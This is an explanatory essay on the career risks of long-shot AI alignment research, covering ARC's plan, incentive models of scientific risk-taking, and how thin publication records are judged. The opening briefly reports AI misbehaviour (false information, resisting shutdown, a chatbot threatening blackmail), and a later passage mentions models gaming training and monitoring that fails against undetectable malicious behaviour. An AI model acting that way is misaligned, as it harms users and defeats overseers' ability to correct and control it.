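# Career risk and career stage in long-shot AI alignment research

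## What a researcher risks by working on a long shot

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. A system that pursues other goals, or behaves in ways nobody intended, is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment broadly, as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and includes behaviours ranging from giving false information to resisting shutdown. An early version of one leading chatbot, for example, produced messages that threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. Researchers do not know whether current methods will be enough for much more capable systems. Most work on improving those methods. A smaller number look for something fundamentally new, and most of that group will probably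 fail.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical staff in 67 active organisations, twice the headcount estimated for 2022. The estimate is based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of guesswork, and one reader who compared it with the earlier edition suspected that the true number was 50 to 100% higher. Even if the higher number is right, a researcher whose project fails has few specialist employers to apply to.

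### Long shots and incremental work

A long-shot bet is a research project that is unlikely to succeed but would have a very large payoff if it did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, is pursuing one. Its founder, Paul Christiano, came back to lead it in 2026 and set out the plan in *Returning to ARC*.

Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, learn by adjusting huge numbers of internal values until their outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those values why a network behaves as it does. ARC wants to find a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour in training, an account of how the internal arithmetic produces that behaviour. Its researchers would use the explanation to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations, and use the predictions to define a better target for training. This requires every regularity in a computation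 to have a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation not be much harder than finding the behaviour was during training, which he puts at less than even odds.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers redundant. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Taking the odds into account, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years lowers that risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses, and he had an incentive to sound optimistic because he runs the project and was recruiting for it in the same post. Still, he was hardly overselling it, since he gave it a 90% chance of missing its main goals.

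Incremental research is work likely to give a modest, publishable result within months. One example is work on inoculation prompting, in which trainers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it is less inclined to misbehave later, when the instruction is gone. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists four papers on the technique. A researcher could try it on a different model or kind of misbehaviour and measure whether the bad behaviour becomes rarer, and would then have a result to write up, though it might be dull.

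Incremental projects fail too. In *AGI safety career advice* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), alignment researcher Richard Ngo warns newcomers that most projects and most research directions do not succeed. He describes research as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few successes account for most of the value. He thinks this is even more true of alignment theory, the search for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. In 2023 he listed Christiano's earlier theoretical work among the directions that excited him most, though he was not optimistic about any of them. He wanted people to pursue them anyway, because even a partial success on such fundamental problems could matter a great deal.

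### A hundred researchers at 3%

Suppose that 100 researchers each take on a different long shot. Each has a 3% chance of a breakthrough, and the result of one project has no bearing on any other. The chance that all of them fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, which comes to about 4.8%. So the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%:

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

On average three of them succeed, and about 97 end with nothing.

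When 100 researchers each pursue a long shot with a 3% chance of success, the portfolio is excellent for everyone who would benefit from a breakthrough. But each researcher has a 97% chance of spending years on something that does not work. If each attempt takes four years, a forty-year career has room for ten, and the chance that all ten fail is still about 74%.

The 95% also depends heavily on the projects being independent. Suppose instead that all 100 rest on the same idea about how neural networks learn, and that the idea has a 30% chance of being right. Each project has a 10% chance of a breakthrough if the idea is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each researcher still has a 3% chance of a breakthrough, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 95% to about 30%, because every project fails in the 70% of cases where the idea is wrong.

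This is a concern in alignment, though the best-known statement of it is about mainstream work rather than long shots. Christiano divides most current research into shaping what AI systems learn, preventing them from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. He describes the bets within the first group as "very correlated with one another", because none of them will work if very capable models end up gaming their training however developers set it up. He thinks methods for monitoring and containing AI systems are also likely to fail together, once human supervisors can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. He puts the chance that existing methods fail before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30%, and much of his case for ARC is that it could succeed in those circumstances.

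The field gains most from researchers who choose bets unlike everyone else's, but fewer people can judge whether a researcher's work on an unusual bet was done well.

### What failure costs

The most visible risk is a thin publication record. Someone who spends three years on an approach that fails may have few or no papers to show for it, while a colleague on incremental projects has published several.

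A researcher whose project fails can still have published work to show for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, worked on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that a person can understand. In 2025 the team published negative results on the tool and announced that it was giving it lower priority. Arb Research lists the write-up among the company's outputs for the year. The team could publish these results because it had run experiments that other people could check. A theorist who has failed to find the right definition of a concept usually has no such experiments to report.

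A long shot also does less harm to a researcher's career if it fails quickly, because one lost year is much easier to explain to an employer than five. Christiano expects that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because the claim is specific enough to be false.

The second cost is harder to see from outside the field. Legible output is work whose quality an outside employer or funder can judge without deep knowledge of the problem. A method that halves the error rate on a standard test is legible, since a recruiter who has never thought about alignment can compare the two numbers. Four hundred pages of notes on what it means for a mind to have values are not. The recruiter cannot tell whether they come from someone who nearly solved the problem or from someone who was confused from the first page, and will probably treat both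 people the same way. (Given what the recruiter knows, that is not unreasonable.)

The researcher who writes as TsviBT spent about a decade on what they regard as the core of the alignment problem. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT writes that the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that people who work on them should expect less funding, fewer research posts, less mentoring and fewer collaborators. This is personal advice, offered without evidence, and TsviBT says it is not a consensus view. TsviBT suggests doing some legible work alongside, keeping a line of retreat, and not feeling too bad about deciding that the sacrifice is too great.

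Arb Research's survey offers some indirect support for the claim. The reviewers tried to include early-stage and illegible work but concede that they mostly captured legible work, meaning "things you can write a paper on already". People who use the survey to find out who is doing what will therefore tend to miss the researchers who most need to be noticed.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* uses "legible" to describe safety problems rather than a researcher's output. A problem is legible in this sense if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem in it, so solving that problem brings the release forward while the problems they cannot see remain unsolved. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. If he is right, the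 work that most needs doing often earns a researcher the least credit. But work on an obscure problem can still produce legible output, such as a proof that a mathematician can check without caring about the question behind it.

The third risk is a harder job search, which follows largely from the other two. A failed long shot builds some career capital, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that make later jobs easier to get. But specialised skills are worth most to employers who do the same kind of work, and the more theoretical long shots have very few such employers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts a total of 12 people in the active groups under "agent foundations" (roughly, the mathematical study of what an ideal reasoning agent would be) and "theoretical AI safety research". The categories are crude and some theorists are surely counted under other labels,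 but 12 people out of about 600 is a very small job market.

### Where alignment researchers work

How serious these risks are depends on who employs or funds the researcher, because universities, AI companies, nonprofits and grantmakers ask for different proof of ability and wait different lengths of time for it.

Universities judge researchers after several years, mainly on their publications and the opinions of other academics. The deadline is the thesis for doctoral students and tenure for junior professors. *Tenure*, by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), defines a tenured appointment as an indefinite one that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a whole programme. According to the AAUP, most institutions grant tenure after a long probation that ends in an extensive review, and those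 who do not pass lose their posts. The AAUP's 1940 statement of principles, which more than 280 scholarly and educational organisations have endorsed, sets a normal maximum of seven years for the probation.

A failed long shot is a greater career risk before tenure than after it. An assistant professor who starts one in the first year and sees it fail in the fifth has perhaps two years left to build a record for the tenure review. A tenured colleague can have the same failure and keep the job, though tenure does not guarantee grants, students or a good reputation.

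AI companies want demonstrated technical skill. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job advert from July, requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and experience working with research teams. It lists applied research on the safety of leading AI systems as an advantage. The requirements for scientists are higher. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment*, an undated advert still on a job board, calls for a doctorate in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. People with thin records could therefore qualify, although it is unclear from the adverts how hiring managers view a three-year gap. Researchers at these companies keep their salaries when a project fails, but the pace is quick. Arb Research's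 partial list of safety publications for 2025 includes 13 from OpenAI, 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic.

Nonprofits usually hire for a particular research agenda and look for signs that a candidate can do that kind of work. Their staff already understand the problem, so they can judge work that would baffle a company recruiter. This makes them the natural place for researchers whose output is hard for outsiders to assess. How long they can wait for results depends on their donors and the agenda. ARC is planning for the next few years but may know within a year that its approach has failed. Nonprofits also have few positions. ARC had four staff in the 2025 count.

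An independent researcher works without an employer, usually on short personal grants or savings. This route requires the least proof at the start. Grantmakers want a plausible proposal and some reason to trust the applicant (the Long-Term Future Fund paid individuals until it closed), and a person living on savings needs nobody's approval. But when a short grant runs out, the researcher has to show progress, often well before a long shot could produce any. If the project fails, there may be no supervisor to vouch for the quality of the work. Ngo advises people who want to start without a mentor to choose research with fast feedback, which is close to the opposite of a long shot.

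The same failed project can therefore hurt a tenured professor's pride and end an independent researcher's career. Ngo advises junior researchers to assume that high-level conceptual research is useless until it leads to working code or proved theorems. He thinks that stepping back to think about solutions in general may suit people who already have years of hands-on experience. Those people also tend to have more to fall back on, which suggests leaving long shots to them. But permanent posts reward past work, usually publishable work, and it is far from obvious that the people who hold them have the best chance of a breakthrough.

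## Why rewarding results pushes scientists towards safe projects

A hiring committee can count a candidate's papers, but if there are none, it usually cannot tell whether the candidate spent three years failing to solve a hard problem or doing very little. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) built a mathematical model of this difficulty to explain why scientists avoid risky projects even while funders complain that nobody proposes any. They argue that the rewards that make people work hard also discourage them from taking risks.

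### The model step by step

Economists call this a hidden-action model, in which one party rewards another for work it cannot observe. Here the scientific community as a whole sets the rewards for each kind of result through its hiring norms, tenure standards and habits of giving credit. Each scientist privately chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. Close colleagues may know both, but they rarely decide who gets a permanent job or a prize. The wider community does, and it sees a CV, which lists publications but not the hours worked or the risky projects that failed.

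Gross and Bergstrom assume that hard work is a burden to scientists, but that a risky project is no more tiring than a safe one. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but any result it does produce is worth more on average. Scientists dislike risks to their livelihood, though not scientific risk in itself, so they prefer a steady income to a gamble with the same average payoff. The more science the community produces, the more the public gives it to share among its members.

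A scientist who takes risk $r$ and puts in effort $e$ ends up with a result of value $v$, which is zero if the project fails. The community then pays $w(v)$, where "pay" includes jobs and prestige as well as money. The scientist's payoff is

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}[u(w(v))] - c(e)$$

Here $u$ is the scientist's satisfaction from the pay, averaged over all possible outcomes, and $c$ is the satisfaction lost to effort. Scientists choose $r$ and $e$ to maximize this payoff, and the community chooses $w$ knowing that they will.

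If everyone could see how hard scientists worked, the community would do best to pay all hard-working scientists the same, whatever they found. Someone who worked hard and found nothing would clearly have been unlucky, and a flat salary would insure them against that. They would also have no reason to avoid risk, so the community could have them take whatever level of risk produces the most science. This would be true even if nobody could see how risky a project was.

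When the community can't observe effort, a flat salary doesn't work because scientists can collect it without doing anything. The community has to pay more for publications than for failures, which makes risky projects less attractive because they fail more often. It could offset this by paying much more for major discoveries than for minor ones, but that makes incomes more uncertain, which scientists dislike. So it compromises by accepting somewhat flatter rewards and somewhat safer science.

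### A worked example

The following example uses made-up numbers and does not come from Gross and Bergstrom's paper. Suppose a scientist's satisfaction is the square root of their pay, so pay of 25 gives a satisfaction of 5 and pay of 100 gives 10. Working hard lowers satisfaction by 1. A job outside research gives a satisfaction of 5. A scientist who shirks never succeeds.

An employer who can see effort pays 36 to anyone who works, whether or not the project succeeds. This pay is worth 6 to the scientist. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves 5, which equals the value of the outside job.

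An employer who cannot see effort has to make working at least as attractive as shirking and collecting the pay for failure. The cheapest way is to pay 25 for failure, which is worth 5, and add a bonus for success that is worth 1 on average. If the project has an 80% chance of success, the bonus must be worth 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Success is then worth 6.25 in total, which requires pay of about 39. If the chance is 20%, the bonus must be worth 5, so success is worth 10 in total and requires pay of 100.

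| Chance of success | Pay for failure | Pay for success | Average pay | Average pay if effort were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 39 | 36.25 | 36 |
| 20% | 25 | 100 | 40 | 36 |
| 3% | 25 | 1,469 | 68 | 36 |

With a chance of success $p$, hidden effort adds $(1-p)/p$ to the average cost of employing the scientist. That is almost nothing for a safe project, but it nearly doubles the cost of a project with a 3% chance. The extra money only compensates the scientist for the uncertainty, so they are no better off.

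The employer may also be unable to see which project the scientist has chosen. The first row's pay scheme would leave a scientist who worked on the 20% project with 4.25, which is worse than shirking. Under the second row's scheme, a scientist could take the 80% project, collect 100 for an easy success and end up with 8. The employer therefore has to pay 39 for an ordinary success and reserve the 100 for a success that only a risky project can produce. This requires someone who can tell the two kinds of success apart, which is a problem for researchers whose output is hard for outsiders to judge.

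### When scientists set their own rewards

The same example shows why scientists who design their own reward scheme choose too little risk. Suppose a success is worth 50 to science on the 80% project and 210 on the 20% project, so their average values are 40 and 42. Suppose also that scientists as a group receive exactly the value they produce and agree on how to share it.

If effort were visible, the scientists would all take the risky project and share 42 equally, which would leave each of them with 5.48, compared with 5.32 from the safe project. When effort is hidden, they have to pay part of the money as bonuses for success, which leaves each of them with at most 5.30 from the safe project and 5.16 from the risky one. They would vote for the safe project, and science would lose about 5% of its output. A planner who cared only about output would choose the risky project and leave the scientists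 worse off.

Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example has the same pattern. At full effort, a project with risk $r$ yields a publication with probability $1-r$, and the publication is worth $r$ on average. Average output is therefore $r(1-r)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $r = 0.5$. A planner can design rewards that achieve this maximum. The reward scheme that scientists prefer produces about 0.203, roughly a fifth less, because under it they take less risk and work less hard.

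Bergstrom told the science journalist George Musser that if scientists billed by the hour, as lawyers do, they might have more job security and take more risks (Musser, 2026, *Risky Business*). But he would not welcome hourly billing himself. "I don't want anybody looking over my shoulder and counting face time," he said.

Gross and Bergstrom proved their result only for the case where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the quality of the publication. When they let effort affect both, a numerical example gave the same result, but they could not prove that this would always happen. They also assume that all scientists are identical and that each runs a single study. Real researchers can run a safe project alongside a risky one, and a good researcher can often rescue something publishable from a failed project.

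### How well the model fits alignment

Gross and Bergstrom had in mind people working alone or in small teams, on projects that last from a few months to a single career. Most theoretical alignment research is done this way. Their central assumption is that the people who hand out rewards cannot see effort. This fits an independent researcher with a one-year grant well, because the funder may see little between the application and the final report.

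In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute asks whether scientists' effort is really so hard to uncover, and suggests that better line managers could track it and even reward it. Gross and Bergstrom answer that university supervisors mostly go by the wider community's opinion of a researcher, so what they know about effort counts for little. This is less of a problem at a group as small as the Alignment Research Center, where everyone presumably knows who is working hard and the centre can pay a steady salary through a long run of failures. But when one of its researchers applies elsewhere, the new employer has to go by their CV, although a strong reference may offset some of the failures.

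Curry also objects that the model gives failed studies a value of zero, though null results have some value because they stop other people from repeating the work. Gross and Bergstrom accept that journals for null results could make risky work more attractive. Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its design before anyone knows the result, could do the same. Gross and Bergstrom expect these options to help surveys, clinical trials and replications more than mathematical or theoretical work, so alignment theorists would gain less from them than colleagues who run experiments.

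Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, has a very short model in which publicising failures makes experts with high reputations less cautious. He also finds that concern for reputation does not by itself make people cautious if the safe option reveals nothing about their ability and the public is as likely to see a failure as a success. In most research the public is much less likely to see a failure, so this result gives some reason to publish failures even when nobody will cite them.

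A donor who mainly wants alignment solved is closer to Gross and Bergstrom's planner than a university is, because the donor does not have to choose the scheme researchers like best. Curry suggests that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose programme directors pick the projects they think will lead to breakthroughs, may be such a planner. Gross and Bergstrom doubt that a true planner could exist in science, since anyone in that role would have to ask scientists which discoveries mattered. Alignment donors have the same problem, and alignment researchers disagree about what would count as progress.

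### Why cautious labs may train more successors

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists play safe because they respond to rewards. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) shows how a field could drift towards caution even if no scientist did. It adapts an earlier simulation in which successful labs train students who found their own labs and work much as their supervisors did.

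Each run of O'Connor's simulation starts with 100 labs, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. A cautious lab has an 80% chance of success in each round and earns one unit of credit when it succeeds. A risk-taking lab earns between 2 and 20 units per success, depending on the settings, but it succeeds less often. Its success rate is drawn at random, with low rates common, and between about a quarter and a half of the risk-taking labs never succeed.

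After each round of research, the program picks some labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another random group and lets the lab with the most credit found a new one, which is the same kind of lab as its parent. A new cautious lab has the same 80% success rate as its parent, while a new risk-taking lab inherits its parent's rate only some of the time and otherwise gets a new one drawn at random. O'Connor varied the chance of inheriting from 0 to 1. She ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds in each run, and recorded which kind of lab had taken over.

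Risk-taking labs did better than expected from their average results. In one set of runs, a risky success earned 10 units and the average risk-taking lab succeeded about 5% of the time, so it earned about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious lab. Yet the two kinds took over equally often. When a risky success earned about 16 units, the averages were equal and the risk-takers won every run. Only labs near the top could found new ones, and the labs at the very top were mostly risk-takers that had done unusually well. Harsher competition helped the risk-takers further.

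Cautious labs came to dominate when success was hard to pass on. With a reward of 7 units, risk-taking spread if new labs inherited their parents' success rates, but mostly died out if they had to draw their own. O'Connor explains that if an economist models household bargaining, a competent student can do the same, but a student of Einstein is unlikely to repeat Einstein's successes. A risk-taker who gets lucky may place several students in good jobs, but those students are no more likely to succeed than any other risk-taker. A cautious lab's students do as well as their supervisor did, and so do their own students.

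O'Connor presents this as an account of how a field could become cautious, without claiming that any field has. She also notes that she omitted the short time young researchers have to publish before they need a job, which might favour dependable projects. The advantage of caution depends on the size of the reward. When the reward was 16 units, the risk-takers won every run even though their students inherited nothing.

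The part about passing on success seems to fit alignment. Someone who learns to test inoculation prompting, section one's example of incremental research, can teach a student to run the same test on another AI model, but someone who finds the right definition of a hard concept cannot teach a student to find the next one. The rest fits less well. The field in O'Connor's model always has 100 labs, while alignment research has been growing fast, and a new alignment group can start because a donor likes its founder's idea. Many groups also have no doctoral students. She also assumes that everyone recognises a risky success and gives it full credit, which is doubtful for work that few people can follow.

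*How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) looks at competition from the individual's side and also finds that it encourages risk. When many candidates compete for few prizes, a modest success wins nothing, so even cautious people have to take risks, which may be why some junior researchers do. But the effect weakens as judges become worse at telling good results from ordinary ones. If the judges' scores are pure noise, everyone should choose the safest project available. This matters for alignment theory because an outside committee may struggle to tell a brilliant success from a competent failure.

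### How often scientists try something new

Models can show that a pressure is possible, but finding out whether scientists respond to it requires evidence of what they do. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied biomedicine and chemistry using about 6.5 million abstracts from a medical database. They recorded which chemicals appeared together in each abstract and treated each pair as a link in a growing network of knowledge. A paper could repeat a link from earlier papers, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a new chemical.

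Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals were repeats, 12.4% were new connections between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed over the 25 years, although the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22:1 to 188:1. One paper can contain many links, but more than 60% of papers made no new connection, according to a University of California, Los Angeles press release on the published version, *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015).

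Scientists may be less cautious than they appear from published papers. Most possible links between chemicals are probably worthless, and failed attempts at new ones rarely reach a journal, so scientists try more new links than appear in the data.

Foster and colleagues then asked whether novel work gets enough extra citations to make up for its risk of failure. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average over three years, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who cared only about average citations should therefore try for a new link if it is at least 76% as likely to work as a repeat project (8.38 ÷ 11.00), and for a new chemical if it is at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues thought novel projects were unlikely to succeed that often and concluded that safe projects usually bring more citations on average. They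 had no data on failed projects, so their conclusion rests on a guess, though a reasonable one.

The gap is much larger for the long shots in section one. If an incremental project succeeds 80% of the time and a long shot 3% of the time, the long shot's paper needs about 27 times as many citations to break even. New-chemical papers, which are only a loose stand-in for long shots, received about one and a half times as many citations as repeat papers. A true breakthrough might well receive more than 27 times the usual number, but a researcher would have to be confident of that in advance.

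Scientists can earn prizes as well as citations. Foster and colleagues collected papers that winners of 137 prizes wrote in the 30 years before their award, and found more new links and new chemicals in them than in ordinary papers. They suggest that scientists take more risks than citations justify because a few of them hope for such recognition. But a study of prizewinners leaves out everyone who took similar risks and didn't win a prize.

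Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*. They matched 7,353 winners of 2,460 prizes with scientists in the same field and at the same career stage who had as many publications and citations up to the prize year. The winners' papers became more innovative than their matches' papers about four or five years before the prize and remained so for the rest of the winners' careers. Tian and colleagues measured innovation partly by how unusual a paper's combination of references was, and they do not claim that innovation caused the prizes.

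The study also leaves out the people who matter most here, scientists whose gambles left them with few papers, because they could not match a prizewinner's record. It therefore compares successful scientists only with each other. It suggests that unusual work helps people who already publish well to win prizes, but it doesn't show whether someone with a thin record should attempt it.

Foster and colleagues recommend separating job security from productivity early in a career, as Bell Labs did in the mid-twentieth century, when its scientists could work on a project for years before anyone evaluated it. Tenure does something similar, but only after the probation years. They also suggest funding people rather than projects. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, security works best where someone close to the researcher can see whether they are working. A company research lab or a small nonprofit can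 provide that kind of oversight fairly easily. A funder with dozens of independent researchers on short grants would need staff who understand the work and have time to follow it.

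## How machine-learning employers read a thin publication record

Suppose a researcher called Ruth has spent three years looking for a formal definition of what it means for an AI system to have a goal. She lived on small grants, and the project failed. She has 150 pages of notes, eight posts on a research forum, some code from an experiment in her last year, and one paper, which a conference rejected. A senior researcher who worked alongside her for four months thinks highly of her. Ruth now wants a PhD place or a job, and most people who could offer her one will look at her publications first.

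### What records successful applicants have

There is good data on how much computer scientists publish, but very poor data on how much they had published when they were admitted or hired.

The evidence on PhD admissions is mostly anecdotal. Tim Dettmers's blog advice to machine-learning applicants (2018) puts recommendations from respected professors first and research experience second. Dettmers says that committees measure experience by publications, first authorship and the prestige of the conference, but he gives no numbers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) covers 172,980 applications to 154 programmes at a large American public university and models admission from grades, research experience and the prominence of referees. It counts students' papers only from the year of enrolment, so it cannot show how many an applicant needs.

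Better data exist on faculty hiring. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) links 4,656 computer science professors in the United States to their full publication histories, the year they were hired and the prestige of their department. The study uses these data to predict placement from co-authorship, but they could also be used to count how many papers each professor had when hired. That count would leave out candidates who had just as many papers and didn't get a job.

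AI companies do not release the publication records of the research scientists they hire. Someone could compile them from CVs and publication databases, but no such dataset seems to be public, and claims about how many papers a company expects are hearsay.

The best comparison is therefore with how much people in the field publish. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted computer science papers from 2010 to 2025, mainly on the preprint server arXiv. In 2023–2025, the average author who posted anything in a given year appeared on 2.36 papers. The average paper had 4.75 authors, so if credit is split equally, the average author produced about half a paper a year. Three such years put about seven papers on a CV but represent about one and a half papers' worth of work. Ruth worked alone, so part of the gap between her and a colleague with seven papers comes from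 her lack of co-authors.

Ruth's competitors for the best posts publish more than average. Li and colleagues followed researchers who ranked in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–2020 and were still posting in both 2021 and 2025. The group's median stayed at two first-author papers a year, or six in the time Ruth spent on her project. Its mean rose by about a third because a minority became far more prolific. Li and colleagues warn employers not to raise their expectations to match the mean, since the typical author even in this group publishes no more than before.

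A year without papers is common. Of the roughly 156,000 people who posted a computer science paper in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025. But many of them had probably finished a degree and left research, so this doesn't show that employers forgive a gap.

### Why employers count papers anyway

Employers and admissions committees in this field have too many applicants. Parenthetically Speaking's guide *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* describes the AI fields as "absolutely flooded with applicants". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* on the AI news site Transformer. Many leading computer science departments also froze faculty hiring or changed their priorities partway through the 2024–2025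 season, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department.

A department with 500 applicants cannot read everybody's work. Counting papers might take five minutes per applicant, or about 42 hours in total. Spending five hours reading each applicant's papers, which is not long for theoretical research, would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Counting papers also lets the department use other experts' judgement without extra effort. The programme chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, report that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, about four per submitted paper.

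A filter of this kind can be sensible for the employer and still exclude good people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 500 applicants are excellent, and that 35 of those 50 have at least three papers, as do 90 of the other 450. An employer who considers only applicants with at least three papers is left with 125, of whom 28% are excellent. Of the 375 it rejects, 4% are excellent. Those 15 people lose their chance, and the employer never finds out that they were excellent. If it has four posts to fill, it has no reason to change the filter, because 35 excellent applicants remain.

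Ruth is in the group of 375, and nothing on her CV lets the employer distinguish her from the 360 or so who deserve to be there. Hiring committees could discount papers from safe projects, but Musser points out that even forgiving colleagues prefer a paper to a story about a risk that didn't work out.

### How much luck goes into one acceptance

The reviews that employers rely on are quite noisy. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, the overlap would have been about a quarter.

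The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on 882 papers that went to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees gave different verdicts on 203 of them, or 23%. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had drawn lots they would have disagreed on about 35%:

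$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 0.351$$

When two committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected half of the papers the other accepted and accepted about 15% of those the other rejected.

NeurIPS is inconsistent in choosing its top papers for a talk or "spotlight", though an employer might reasonably treat these honours as the strongest evidence. When two committees reviewed the same submissions, one chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

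It isn't clear that growth has made reviewing worse. Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the rate of disagreement hardly changed. The field has kept growing since. The five conferences covered by *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs say that this scale adds noise, because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and the existing ones may not know the newer topics. They also noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed critical in private. These are insiders' impressions, and the chairs didn't repeat the two-committee test.

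A paper can be rejected for reasons unrelated to its content. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected 497 submissions in 2026, about 2% of the total, because their authors had broken the rules on using AI while reviewing other people's work.

This luck matters most to people with few papers. Suppose a paper good enough for one NeurIPS committee has a 50% chance with the next (the true chance is higher for clear cases and lower for borderline ones). Someone who submits six such papers has a 1 in 64 chance of getting none accepted, while someone who submits one has a 1 in 2 chance. A researcher on incremental projects submits enough papers for the luck to average out, but a long-shot project may produce one paper in three years, and one unlucky panel can leave the researcher with no publications.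 Ruth should resubmit her rejected paper.

Theoretical work is at a further disadvantage because there is so little of it for reviewers to become familiar with. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers 56,800 papers, 92% of them empirical.

### What a paper is worth when AI can help write it

AI systems have made papers easier to write, which should make a publication list weaker evidence of effort. The study most often linked with this question doesn't quite address it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, leaving out computer science. Hao and colleagues looked for research that used AI as a method, for instance by training a neural network on experimental data. Musser's article mistakenly describes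 the study as one of papers that AI had partly or wholly written.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI methods published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. The advantage held when they compared people with similar early careers, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. As a group, the AI-based papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others and clustered in areas with plenty of data. So scientists using these tools benefited from moving towards questions that already had data, but a researcher looking for the right definition of a concept has none.

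The main evidence on writing itself comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They built a detector by asking an AI model to rewrite older abstracts and comparing its choice of words with the originals. They then searched 2.1 million preprints for authors whose abstracts suddenly began to look AI-assisted. After that point, these authors' output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on which of three preprint servers they used, relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

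The gain is probably smaller than that. Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot show cause and effect, and they left out core AI research, the area closest to alignment. Li and colleagues cite a critique that dating someone's adoption of AI from the first paper in which it is detected tends to pick out a period when that person was already writing a lot. Their own counts also show no general surge in output per author in computer science. Growth in the number of authors accounted for at least 91% of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025, by both of their counting methods. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also describes the overall effect so far as limited, based on changes in scientific vocabulary and terminology. The gain may be larger now, though, because Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024 and the models have improved a great deal since.

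Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about quality is more worrying for applicants. In papers without signs of AI help, more complex prose went with a better chance of publication. In AI-assisted papers the relationship reversed, and the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. An evaluator can no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of care. They expect editors and reviewers to rely more on authors' pedigree and institution, which would hurt an independent researcher with neither.

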